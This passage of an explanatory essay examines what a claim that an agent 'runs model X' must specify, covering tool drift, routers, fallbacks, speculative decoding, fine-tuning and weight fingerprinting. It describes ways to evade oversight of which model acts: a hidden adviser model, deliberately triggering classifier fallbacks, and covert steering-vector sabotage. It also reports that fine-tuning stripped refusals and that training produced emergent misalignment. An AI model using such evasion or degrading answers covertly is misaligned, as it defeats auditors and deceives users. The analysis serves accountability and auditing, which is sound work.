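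The configuration should therefore state which file names the harness loads. A path doesn't identify the text, because someone may edit the file without moving it. If only the furniture maker writes the file, it works like an extension of the system prompt, and the claim should fix its version. If outside contractors can edit the file, the harness should log the text it loaded for each run. Both methods support replay equally well, but fixing the version also makes the furniture maker responsible for the file's contents.

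Remote tools are harder to hold constant because another company can change them at any time. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the tools in its initial set and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertise, two in five silently, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. The registry that lists these servers doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions.

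An update can also change the effect of an action the agent has already learned to take. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a call to GitHub's MCP server that creates a code repository and specifies only its name. The new repository is public under version 1.3.0 but private under version 1.4.0. In another case, one version of a database tool let a call change data even in read-only mode. A later version refused the same call, although the tool description that the model reads had not changed.

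The bolt deal could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the furniture maker's agent tries to cancel the last 2,000 bolts by calling a cancellation tool with only the order number. The old version of the tool cancels whatever the supplier hasn't shipped, and the new one cancels the whole order. The model's action and its probability under the reference policy are the same in both cases. An auditor who compares only the consequences would blame the model for a change in the tool.

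A version number may not be enough to rule this out. *ProbeID* (2026) reports repeated, identical calls to tools on 16 servers. The outputs of seven tools changed, although every server reported the same version throughout. One of the seven reads current conditions, so its output is expected to change. The count excludes three other changes that the researchers traced to their own measuring setup. For the purchasing agent, the configuration can fix the tool descriptions, which are part of the harness, and require the agent to state important arguments explicitly, such as the quantity to cancel. The log should contain every output from the tool. A published hash of the tool's code would also help, but few outside customers can expect one.

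Another agent can also serve as a tool. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* suggests treating two parts as one agent if they were designed for each other and depend on each other, and as separate if each is useful independently. A freight company's agent that quotes delivery dates to anyone who asks is outside the purchasing agent, and its messages are recorded as input.

The provider could abuse this. Suppose the furniture maker sets up an "adviser" on a cheaper model Y, and the purchasing agent's system prompt includes an instruction to follow the adviser's recommendations. The adviser recommends cancelling, and model X cancels. If the advice is treated as recorded input, the cancellation is highly probable under the reference policy, and the claim "I run model X" passes the check even though the decision came from Y. Because the furniture maker controls the adviser and the adviser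 exists only to steer this agent, the adviser's model, prompt and settings belong in the agent's configuration.

### An agent that outlasts its model

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, come close to reversing the division between what defines the agent and what it merely uses. They start from the question of what has to continue for an agent next year to be the same agent as today. Their answer is the triple

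$$P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$$

where *I* is an identity record with the agent's name, relationships and values, *M* is its memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", meaning the versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the host computer are replaceable, and so are the chat accounts through which people reach the agent. Both views count the system prompt and tools as part of the agent. They disagree about the weights and the harness, which Zhao and Zhao leave out, and about the contents of memory, which they include.

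The three components may change over time, provided that each change is traceable and authorized. Continuity requires more than identical contents, because copying the files to two servers creates two agents with the same name and memories. At most one copy may therefore have authority to continue at a time. To move the agent to a new machine or model, the operator stops the old copy and bars it from acting, saves and checks its state, loads that state in the new place, and only then gives the new copy that authority.

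Zhao and Zhao moved one working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, code version and 22 past task numbers survived. In a supervised study, five simple arithmetic tasks moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five finished on the first attempt, as did five controls that never moved. These results show that the records survive a move, but Zhao and Zhao state that the results don't establish that the agent behaves the same afterwards.

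Their companion paper, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that it would. For its benchmark, PAI-Bench, they installed 16 invented identities in agents based on three GPT-5.6 models. When asked directly, the agents named the identity they descended from in all 48 cases, but they mentioned it in only one of 48 free descriptions of themselves. In a follow-up with eight identities, none of the free descriptions contained all three identifiers that Zhao and Zhao looked for, but seven of eight descriptions did when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

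The agents also differed in how well they acted on the values in their identity records. On one half of the identities, agents averaged about 56 percent on this measure with two of the models and 80 percent with the third. Another AI model graded the agents, and a different grader gave noticeably lower scores overall, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The benchmark also compares separate agents rather than swapping the model inside a running one. The results are still evidence that the same identity record can lead to different behavior under different models.

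The persistent view suits questions about obligations and authority. If the supplier has a long-standing arrangement with the purchasing agent, the supplier needs to know whether today's agent still holds the old commitments and may act on them. A change of model shouldn't cancel those commitments. The reference configuration suits questions about conduct, such as how likely this agent is to break an agreement and whether a particular cancellation is consistent with the model it supposedly runs.

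Suppose the furniture maker replaced model X with model Y between the agreement and the cancellation, and moved the identity record, memory and code across correctly. On Zhao and Zhao's account, the agent that canceled is the same agent that promised to buy the bolts, so the furniture maker can't escape the deal by saying a different agent made it. The statement "I run model X" was true on the day of the agreement and false two days later. If the supplier shipped early because it trusted X, it needed a promise that X would still be running when the agent decided whether to honor the deal.

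## Routers, fallbacks, cascades and ensembles behind one model name

The model can also change in the middle of a deal without the furniture maker doing anything. The operator of a model service may keep several models behind one name and switch between them between messages. The configuration covers this with the routing rule ρ, and what a claim must include about ρ depends on how the service divides work among the models.

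### Four ways to combine models

A router reads a request and picks a model, which then writes the whole answer.

A fallback always tries the same model first and uses a substitute to answer only if that model declines or a filter blocks the request. If the block comes halfway through the answer, one message can contain text from both models.

A cascade tries a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a more expensive model if the answer fails the check. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the cheap model proposes action *a*, $g(a)$ the probability that the check lets this action through, and $p(a)$ the expensive model's own probability. The cascade then takes action *a* with probability

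$$\pi(a) = q(a)\,g(a) + \Big(1 - \sum_b q(b)\,g(b)\Big)\,p(a)$$

The cheap model produced any answer that passed the check, even if the expensive model did the checking.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the formula for a simple kind, weighted ensembling, which averages two models' probabilities for each token:

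$$p_{\mathrm{WE}}(x) = w\,p(x) + (1-w)\,q(x)$$

When two models form a weighted ensemble, neither produces the text alone, because every token is drawn from their combined distribution. In the formula for the reference policy, the sum over models is outside the product over tokens, since a router lets one model write the complete text. For a weighted ensemble, the sum has to move inside the product. Other ensembles combine finished pieces of work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Pro became able to run several agents in parallel on different parts of a task in October 2026.

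### Why speculative decoding leaves the policy unchanged

In speculative decoding, a small model can write most of the tokens while the policy remains exactly that of a large one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proposed it as a way to save time. A large model normally runs once for every token it writes, but it can score several proposed tokens in a single run. Suppose X is the large model, with probabilities $p(x)$, and Y the small one, with probabilities $q(x)$:

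1. Y drafts a few tokens.
2. X calculates its own probabilities at each of these positions in parallel.
3. The decoder goes through the draft in order and keeps each token *x* with probability $\min(1,\ p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is $\max(0,\ p(x)-q(x))$ rescaled to add up to 1. If every token passes, it draws one more from X.

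A token can reach the output in two ways. Y drafts it and the decoder keeps it with probability $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. Or the decoder rejects the draft and draws the token as a replacement. Rejection has probability $1 - \sum_v \min(p(v), q(v))$, which is also the number that rescales the residual, so the two cancel and this route contributes $p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$. Together they give

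$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x)$$

In the earlier three-token example, X accepts the supplier's offer with probability 0.665, haggles with 0.245 and cancels with 0.090. Suppose Y's probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Y drafts too many cancellations, so the decoder keeps three in ten of them, which leaves 0.090. It redistributes the rejected 0.21 according to the residual, 0.165 to accepting and 0.045 to haggling, which restores X's probabilities exactly. If the decoder instead sampled a fresh token from X after each rejection, as a cascade would, the chance of cancelling would be 0.109 rather than 0.090.

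In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, the large model ran nine times to produce a sentence of 38 tokens, so at least 29 were the small model's drafts. The proof holds for any draft model, even one that picks tokens at random. A poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change the distribution. *Meet the Future Halfway* (2026) adds the qualification "in exact arithmetic", since rounding can still cause tiny differences. A claim about conduct therefore doesn't depend on which model produced a token. The furniture maker could change the draft model every day, and "X made every decision" would still be true.

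### Lossy variants

The exact rule limits the speedup, because the decoder can accept only as much as the two distributions have in common. Lossy variants accept more. Leviathan and colleagues describe one themselves, in which the decoder multiplies $q(x)$ by a lenience factor *l* between 0 and 1 before comparing it with $p(x)$. No token can then become more than 1/*l* times as likely as X would make it. Other variants accept any drafted token that X considers plausible enough. As *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* shows, the agent is then really sampling from Y, with X only ruling out the tokens it finds implausible. In the bolt example, the rules have these effects:

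| When the decoder accepts Y's token | Chance that the agent cancels |
|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.090 |
| Lenience factor of 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Whenever X rates it at least a tenth as likely as its top token | 0.300 |

*DIVERSED* (2026) presents a theorem that, for a given pair of models, fewer rejections necessarily mean a larger deviation from the large model's distribution.

*Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared five lossy rules with the exact one on six benchmarks and twelve pairs of models, with each rule at its most relaxed setting. On average, the lossy rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round, but the answers were 1.54 times as long. The median length ratio was only 1.08, so a minority of much longer answers drives the average. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of 300 comparisons. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's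 accuracy fell from 70 to 23 percent. Some runs failed because the model kept reasoning until it reached the output limit.

Leviathan and colleagues argue that some lenience might make sense, because even two models trained with the same architecture and data wouldn't have identical distributions. That could justify a claim with a stated tolerance, but not hiding the lenience from the supplier. If the service uses a lossy variant, the claim has to specify the draft model, the acceptance rule and the degree of lenience.

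### Sending 8 percent of steps to another model

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a service that sends a fraction ε of its requests to another model. If the advertised model has distribution *P* and the other has *R*, the service's distribution is

$$Q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,R$$

Suppose 8 percent of the purchasing agent's steps go to Y and the rest go to X. If X would cancel with probability 0.090 and Y with probability 0.300, the mixture cancels with probability 0.92 × 0.090 + 0.08 × 0.300 = 0.107. For any two models, this split changes an action's probability by at most 0.08 compared with using X alone. The action probabilities at each step therefore stay close to X's, which also makes partial routing hard for an auditor to detect.

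The whole run is another matter. If the router decides each step independently, the probability that X handles all 50 steps of a run is

$$0.92^{50} \approx 0.015$$

Y takes four steps in an average run, and X makes every decision in only about 1.5 percent of runs. One step by Y may be enough to change the outcome, because X has to continue from whatever Y promised or ordered.

In practice, routers seldom choose a model independently at each step. If the router picks one model for each whole run, 92 percent of runs stay entirely on X. If every run contains exactly four steps by Y, no run does. Y's average share is 8 percent in both cases, as it is with independent routing, so a claim that X handles "92 percent of requests" doesn't show how many deals X handled alone or which steps went to Y. A furniture maker with its own router could use X for small talk and Y for every decision about cancelling.

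### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI introduced a router to several hundred million ChatGPT users when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the product as a fast model, a deeper reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools it needed and the user's explicit wishes. OpenAI disclosed this design in its launch post and system card, but many users still assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. They complained about uneven answers and the loss of older models. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, said it had fixed faulty routing, and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". ChatGPT also began to show which model had written an answer when users hovered over the Regenerate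 button, according to the news site The Decoder.

In September the router began to override some of these choices. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, after an outcry from GPT-4o users, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained the routing tests in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). By then the triggers had broadened to "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

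Users got no notice of a switch, as The Decoder pointed out, so they had to suspect one before they could ask about it. Even asking may not have settled the matter, because the router worked message by message and could send the question "which model are you?" to a different model from the one that had written the previous answer. Asking which model is active is therefore no substitute for a label on each message.

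OpenAI kept changing the rule. On October 3, it began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a non-reasoning model, for anyone who had selected Auto or another non-reasoning model. On December 11, it announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for users of the free and Go plans, in a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

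The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports two explanations for the rollback. OpenAI cited feedback that these users preferred the standard chat, while an unnamed source told WIRED that slow reasoning models had reduced the number of daily users. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

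A product name can cover several models even without a router. When GPT-6 launched in the ChatGPT chat tab in October 2026, the name referred to GPT-6 Sol on most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on the free and Go plans, while the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. A claim that uses such a name must therefore include the plan, the selected mode and the date.

### The visible fallbacks of Claude Fable

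Anthropic's Claude Fable models tell users when another model has taken over. Automated classifiers check every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what happens to the requests they block:

| Blocked topic | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Claude Opus 5 |
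| Development of frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None |

The list has changed since Fable 5 launched in June 2026, when Opus 4.8 was the only substitute (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). "Fable 5 with Anthropic's fallbacks" therefore refers to different sets of models in June and in December. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers separately, has none of these classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

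In Anthropic's apps, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice, the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. A user who turns the feature off gets a paused conversation instead. In the API, which most developers of agents use, fallback is off by default, and a blocked request simply returns a refusal. A harness therefore has to ask for fallback in each request. If one part of the harness, such as its retry function, leaves the setting out, the same agent can fall back at one step and stop at the next. (The labels cover only these visible fallbacks, not the invisible safeguards that Fable 5 also had.)

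The classifiers read everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services, so the furniture maker doesn't fully control which model negotiates for it. If its agent runs on a Fable model and the supplier attaches a safety sheet with toxicology data for the coating on the bolts, a classifier might block the request and hand the negotiation to Opus 5. A supplier could even do this on purpose, since the side with the weaker agent got worse prices in Anthropic's classified-ads experiment. It is unknown whether this would work reliably, but the possibility is another reason to log every document the agent receives.

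Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes several details that affect what the agent does next:

- If a classifier blocks an answer partway through and the harness is streaming (receiving text as the model writes it), the substitute continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the API removes the partial text and the substitute starts again.
- The substitute may not be able to read the first model's reasoning. The API drops Fable 5.1's reasoning for every model except Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so Opus continues without it.
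- If the substitute is overloaded, the harness gets the refusal after all.
- After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, provided they allow fallbacks. This is only "best-effort", so the original model may return at any time.

Because of the last rule, the steps of a run aren't independent, and auditors can miss some fallbacks. A handoff normally leaves a marker in the response, but a request that goes straight to the substitute leaves none, because no model declined it. The response's model field still names the model that answered, and a separate usage record lists every attempt. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the model the developer requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. In a system with several agents, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the substitute, so one label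 for the whole session isn't enough either.

### How evaluators scored the blend

Because Fable 5 hands some tasks to a substitute model, evaluators had to decide whose answers to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes their solutions from when Opus 4.8 was still the only substitute. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index went to the substitute, and it included those answers in Fable 5's score. Most of these tasks were science questions, so an agent that buys bolts would probably trigger fallbacks far less often, and one that reviews drug trials would trigger them much more often.

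Another company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with fallback to Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Without fallback, the overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and Fable 5's rank fell from second to 94th. The 37.62-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Opus supplied about 40 percent of the correct answers in the higher score.

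Both GPQA scores are accurate, but for different configurations. Someone who uses Fable 5 with fallback can expect the higher one, and a developer who never turned fallback on can expect the lower. Neither measures how well Fable 5's weights would do on all the questions, since nobody outside Anthropic could get Fable 5's answers to the blocked ones.

In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder, at least for GPT-5.5, which scored 23.8 percent on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0 percent overall. The article reports a combined score of 22.0 percent and a refusal rate of about 35 percent, but a 35 percent share would give a combined score of 21.0 percent. In these runs, Claude Code recorded each switch in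 a separate log event rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to sort the runs.

### What the claim has to fix

When an agent can use more than one model, a claim about it has to specify the set of models, the rule that chooses between them, and which model produced each step. It also has to give the settings for each model separately. In Anthropic's API, for example, a substitute can have a different output limit and different reasoning settings from the model it replaces.

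How much of the routing rule the claim can fix depends on who controls the rule. If the furniture maker runs its own router or cascade, the complete rule belongs in the configuration, for the same reason the adviser does in the earlier example. But the furniture maker can't fix Anthropic's classifiers, an outside auditor can't rerun them, and Anthropic updates them, as it did with the biology classifier in August 2026. Their decisions therefore have to be treated as recorded input.

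The furniture maker can still set what happens after a block. Anthropic's API offers a default mode that picks the substitute model by topic, but Anthropic doesn't publish this routing in its API's model listings and may change its recommendations. A developer can instead name up to three substitutes, which the API tries in order. The evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accepts the same list, so evaluators can state exactly which models were allowed to answer when they publish a test result.

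With a label, the auditor can compare a cancellation with its probability under the model that produced it, 0.090 for X or 0.300 for Y, instead of the mixture's 0.107. The auditor can also check whether Y handled more steps than the rule allows. The label is only the operator's statement, like the version field in an ordinary response. For a cascade, the log should also keep the cheaper model's rejected answers so that the auditor can rerun the check. No single model produces a weighted ensemble's output, so the claim has to give the weights instead.

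The harness can also read the label before it acts and refuse to place or cancel an order unless the request came from X. The furniture maker could then truthfully make the stronger claim that X made every such decision, even if a substitute wrote some of the messages in between. The company would still have to name the substitute, because those messages remain in X's context and can influence its decisions.

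## Quantized, fine-tuned, distilled and patched models: sameness by descent

Even if every order the purchasing agent places carries the label X and no substitute is ever used, someone may have compressed the model's weights, trained them further or altered the model while it was running. One way to decide whether the modified model still counts as X is to look at where it came from.

### Operations that make new weights

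Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a block of weights shares one scale, and the file stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7. In a block of four weights where the largest is 1.40, the scale is 1.40/7 = 0.2:

| Original weight | Weight divided by 0.2 | Stored number | Weight the server uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −0.82 | −4.1 | −4 | −0.8 |
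| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.40 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |

If the model multiplies these weights by inputs of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5 and adds up the results, it gets 0.33 with the original weights and 0.30 with the rounded ones. A model computes billions of such products for each token. Many of the rounding errors cancel, but the rest can change which token gets the highest score.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as the furniture maker's old orders. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

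$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter contains about 131,000 weights, or 0.8 percent as many. The furniture maker can save *W'* as a new file or keep the adapter in a separate file. If the adapter is separate, the main file's hash still matches X's, so the claim has to give the adapter's hash as well as the main file's.

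Merging averages the weights of two models, position by position:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w\,\theta_A + (1-w)\,\theta_B$$

This usually works only if both models descend from the same base model, because otherwise the weights in a given position have unrelated functions.

Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities. For a context *x*, training reduces the quantity

$$L = -\sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\,\log p_S(v \mid x)$$

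which is smallest when the student's probabilities $p_S$ equal the teacher's $p_T$. If the teacher's probabilities are secret, the student can learn from text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek's small models did from R1's. Either way, no weights pass from teacher to student. The student starts from random numbers or from some other model.

### Changes made while the model runs

An operator can also change what a model does without changing any file. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, averages the activations at layer ℓ over each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

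$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h_\ell \rightarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Adding this vector to the activations $h_\ell$ during a later request makes the model more likely to refuse, and α sets the strength of the effect. Other pairs of prompts give vectors for other traits. The operator can also switch on an adapter for certain requests only, or rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model.

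A patched model differs from a modified one partly in where the change is stored. A steering vector that is always on has the same effect as a constant added to one layer's output, and the operator could save that constant in the weights file. The two versions would have the same policy but different hashes. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) points out that many different sets of weights compute the same function, for example after a consistent reordering of the model's internal columns. A matching hash is therefore not necessary for the same policy. It is not sufficient either, because a steering vector applied at runtime can change the policy without changing the weights file.

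### The descent criterion

Most people would call a 4-bit copy of model X "X", even though nearly every number in the file is different. Roughly, they treat a model as X if its weights were derived from X's weights by an allowed method. This rule is convenient because nobody has to test the model's behavior, and a model's ancestry never changes.

The rule needs a list of allowed recipes, since "made from X" would otherwise include a copy retrained until it does something else entirely. It also needs a limit on the total change from X, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one. If the claim only required that each round of fine-tuning raise the chance of a cancellation by at most 0.02, ten rounds could raise it from X's 0.090 in the earlier example to 0.290, almost the same as model Y's 0.300. The claim should give the hash of X, each operation in order, and the hash of the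 result.

Two further assumptions are harder to satisfy. Someone must be able to establish what the model came from, and the allowed recipes must preserve whatever the other party relied on.

### Finding a model's relatives

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) proposes drawing public models as a graph, with an arrow for every operation such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging. One model is an ancestor of another if the arrows lead from the first to the second. But fewer than 30 percent of the models on Hugging Face had a recorded parent.

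Where records are missing, researchers compare the models themselves. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the refusal direction described above. They compute it at each of the middle layers, average the results into a single vector per model, and measure the angle between two models' vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Across seven base models, the scores depended on what someone had done to the copy:

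| Change to the base model | Similarity to the base model |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Removal of the safety training | About 0.5 |
| None (independently trained model) | Close to 0 |

In a larger test, Xu and Sheng assigned all 76 quantized, adapted, fine-tuned or merged derivatives to the right one of six families. This perfect result doesn't extend to harsher changes. A pruned Llama model, with many of its weights removed, had a similarity score of only about 0.3 against other Llama derivatives. The student model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's text scored 0.53 to 0.63 against its unpruned relatives. Xu and Sheng attribute the student's lower score to distillation, which doesn't preserve parameters, but the student started with Llama's weights, which probably explains the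 remaining similarity.

Zhang and Goldstein test for *weight homology*, which means that two models' weights go back to the same starting numbers. They work from the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every token:

1. They take the rows for tokens that both models have in common.
2. They find the rotation that best lines up one table with the other.
3. They measure how close this rotation is to a mere reordering of the columns. The score *c* equals the number of columns *n* for identical tables and is far smaller for unrelated ones.
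4. They bound the probability of such a score arising by chance at about $n!\,e^{-c^2/2}$. The factor *n*! allows for the number of possible reorderings.

For a table with 896 columns, the bound falls below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 102. Zhang and Goldstein threw away the embedding table of a small Qwen model with 896 columns, gave the model a different vocabulary and continued its training. After 1.64 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, which is not significant. After 12 billion, it was 325.9, and the bound was about 1 in 10<sup>20,806</sup>. A bound this small depends on the assumption that the best rotation between unrelated models is completely random, but the test made no mistakes on an existing benchmark.

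On 25 further models, the test behaved as an equivalence relation. Every model was related to itself, the relation held in both directions, and two relatives of the same model were always related to each other, so the models could be sorted into families. Merging models from two unrelated families would break this pattern, because the merged model would be related to both.

Unlike descent, however, homology has no direction, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet reconstruct a family tree. If the furniture maker's model turns out to be homologous with X, it could be a descendant of X, its ancestor, or a sibling that another company trained from the same base. The method even counts two models as related if they share only the random numbers they started from. In an experiment with two random seeds and two sets of training text, models with the same seed were related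 and models with different seeds were not, regardless of which text they had learned from.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure how strongly each layer changes the activations, how this strength varies across layers, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families. At a threshold fixed in advance, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. REEF, an older method that compares the activations themselves, classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, partly because of a statistical bias with small samples. Even after correcting the bias, Tang and colleagues found that one Qwen model resembled an unrelated model more closely than it resembled its own fine-tuned version. They suspect that models trained on similar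 text come to represent it in similar ways.

All three methods need access to a model's weights or activations. If X is a closed model on someone else's server, neither the supplier nor the furniture maker can use these methods. Xu and Sheng outline a cryptographic proof that would let the owner publish a fingerprint without revealing the weights, but the proposal is only theoretical.

### Why relatives can behave differently

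Fingerprints that survive more modification reveal less about a model's behavior. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b with six models that other developers had trained further from it, including specialists in finance, mathematics and programming. All six scored close to 1. Zhang and Goldstein took a copy of Llama-3.2-3B and changed only its embedding table, adding random noise as large as the original numbers. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 54.1 to 26.0 percent, about what guessing would give, but its homology score was still 99 percent of the maximum.

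Ordinary training data can do subtler damage. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on general questions and answers, with everything related to safety removed. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests substantially more often than the originals. The rise was much smaller when a model trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content probably mattered more than the process of fine-tuning. After identical training, a Llama model complied with 73 or 82 percent of the requests, depending on the random seed, though some of that gap may come from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7. The description "X, fine-tuned on our old orders" could therefore fit many models, and only a hash identifies a particular one.

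Deliberate modification can change a model's behavior much more. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which models that had refused every unsafe instruction refused only about 1 percent after training with an adapter. They also describe a model that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned to write insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, a result Betley and colleagues named *emergent misalignment*. A modifier who tests only the skill it trained could miss such an effect. If the furniture maker trained its agent to find loopholes in delivery contracts, it would also need to check whether the agent still keeps its own promises.

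It is therefore unsafe, in general, to assume that fine-tuning with an allowed recipe preserves a model's behavior. The assumption is more plausible for mild quantization, though Fraser and colleagues cite evidence that 2-bit copies are easier to misuse than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

Distillation produces the reverse case, a model that behaves like X but has none of X's weights. DeepSeek's Llama-based student learned from R1, but a weight fingerprint correctly identifies it as a Llama, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether it reasons like R1. Models can also resemble each other without distillation. Zhang and Goldstein cite work showing that models of different origins give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. If the supplier cares only about how the agent negotiates, descent from X may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

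### The invisible safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Run-time patches became a public controversy on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The company worried that the model would help other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards, so it announced in the 319-page system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips.

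Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original passage. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", unlike the ones for cybersecurity and biology. They would weaken Fable 5's answers through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes adapters), rather than hand the request to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguards would have affected roughly 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than the average, which would make the share lower.

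Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who calls it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the policy would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

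Anthropic backed down on June 10, a day after the release. Fortune (2026) reported that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model sooner with very few false alarms.

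*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts this reasoning but considers the safeguards worse than the problem they address. Even if they altered only 0.03 percent of requests, many more users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. It argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm.

### Whether those answers came from Fable 5

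Suppose a chip designer received one of the weakened answers and recorded its source as "Fable 5". The record was correct if models are identified by descent, because the model's own developer made the change, prompt modification and steering vectors leave the weights unchanged, and an adapter only adds to them.

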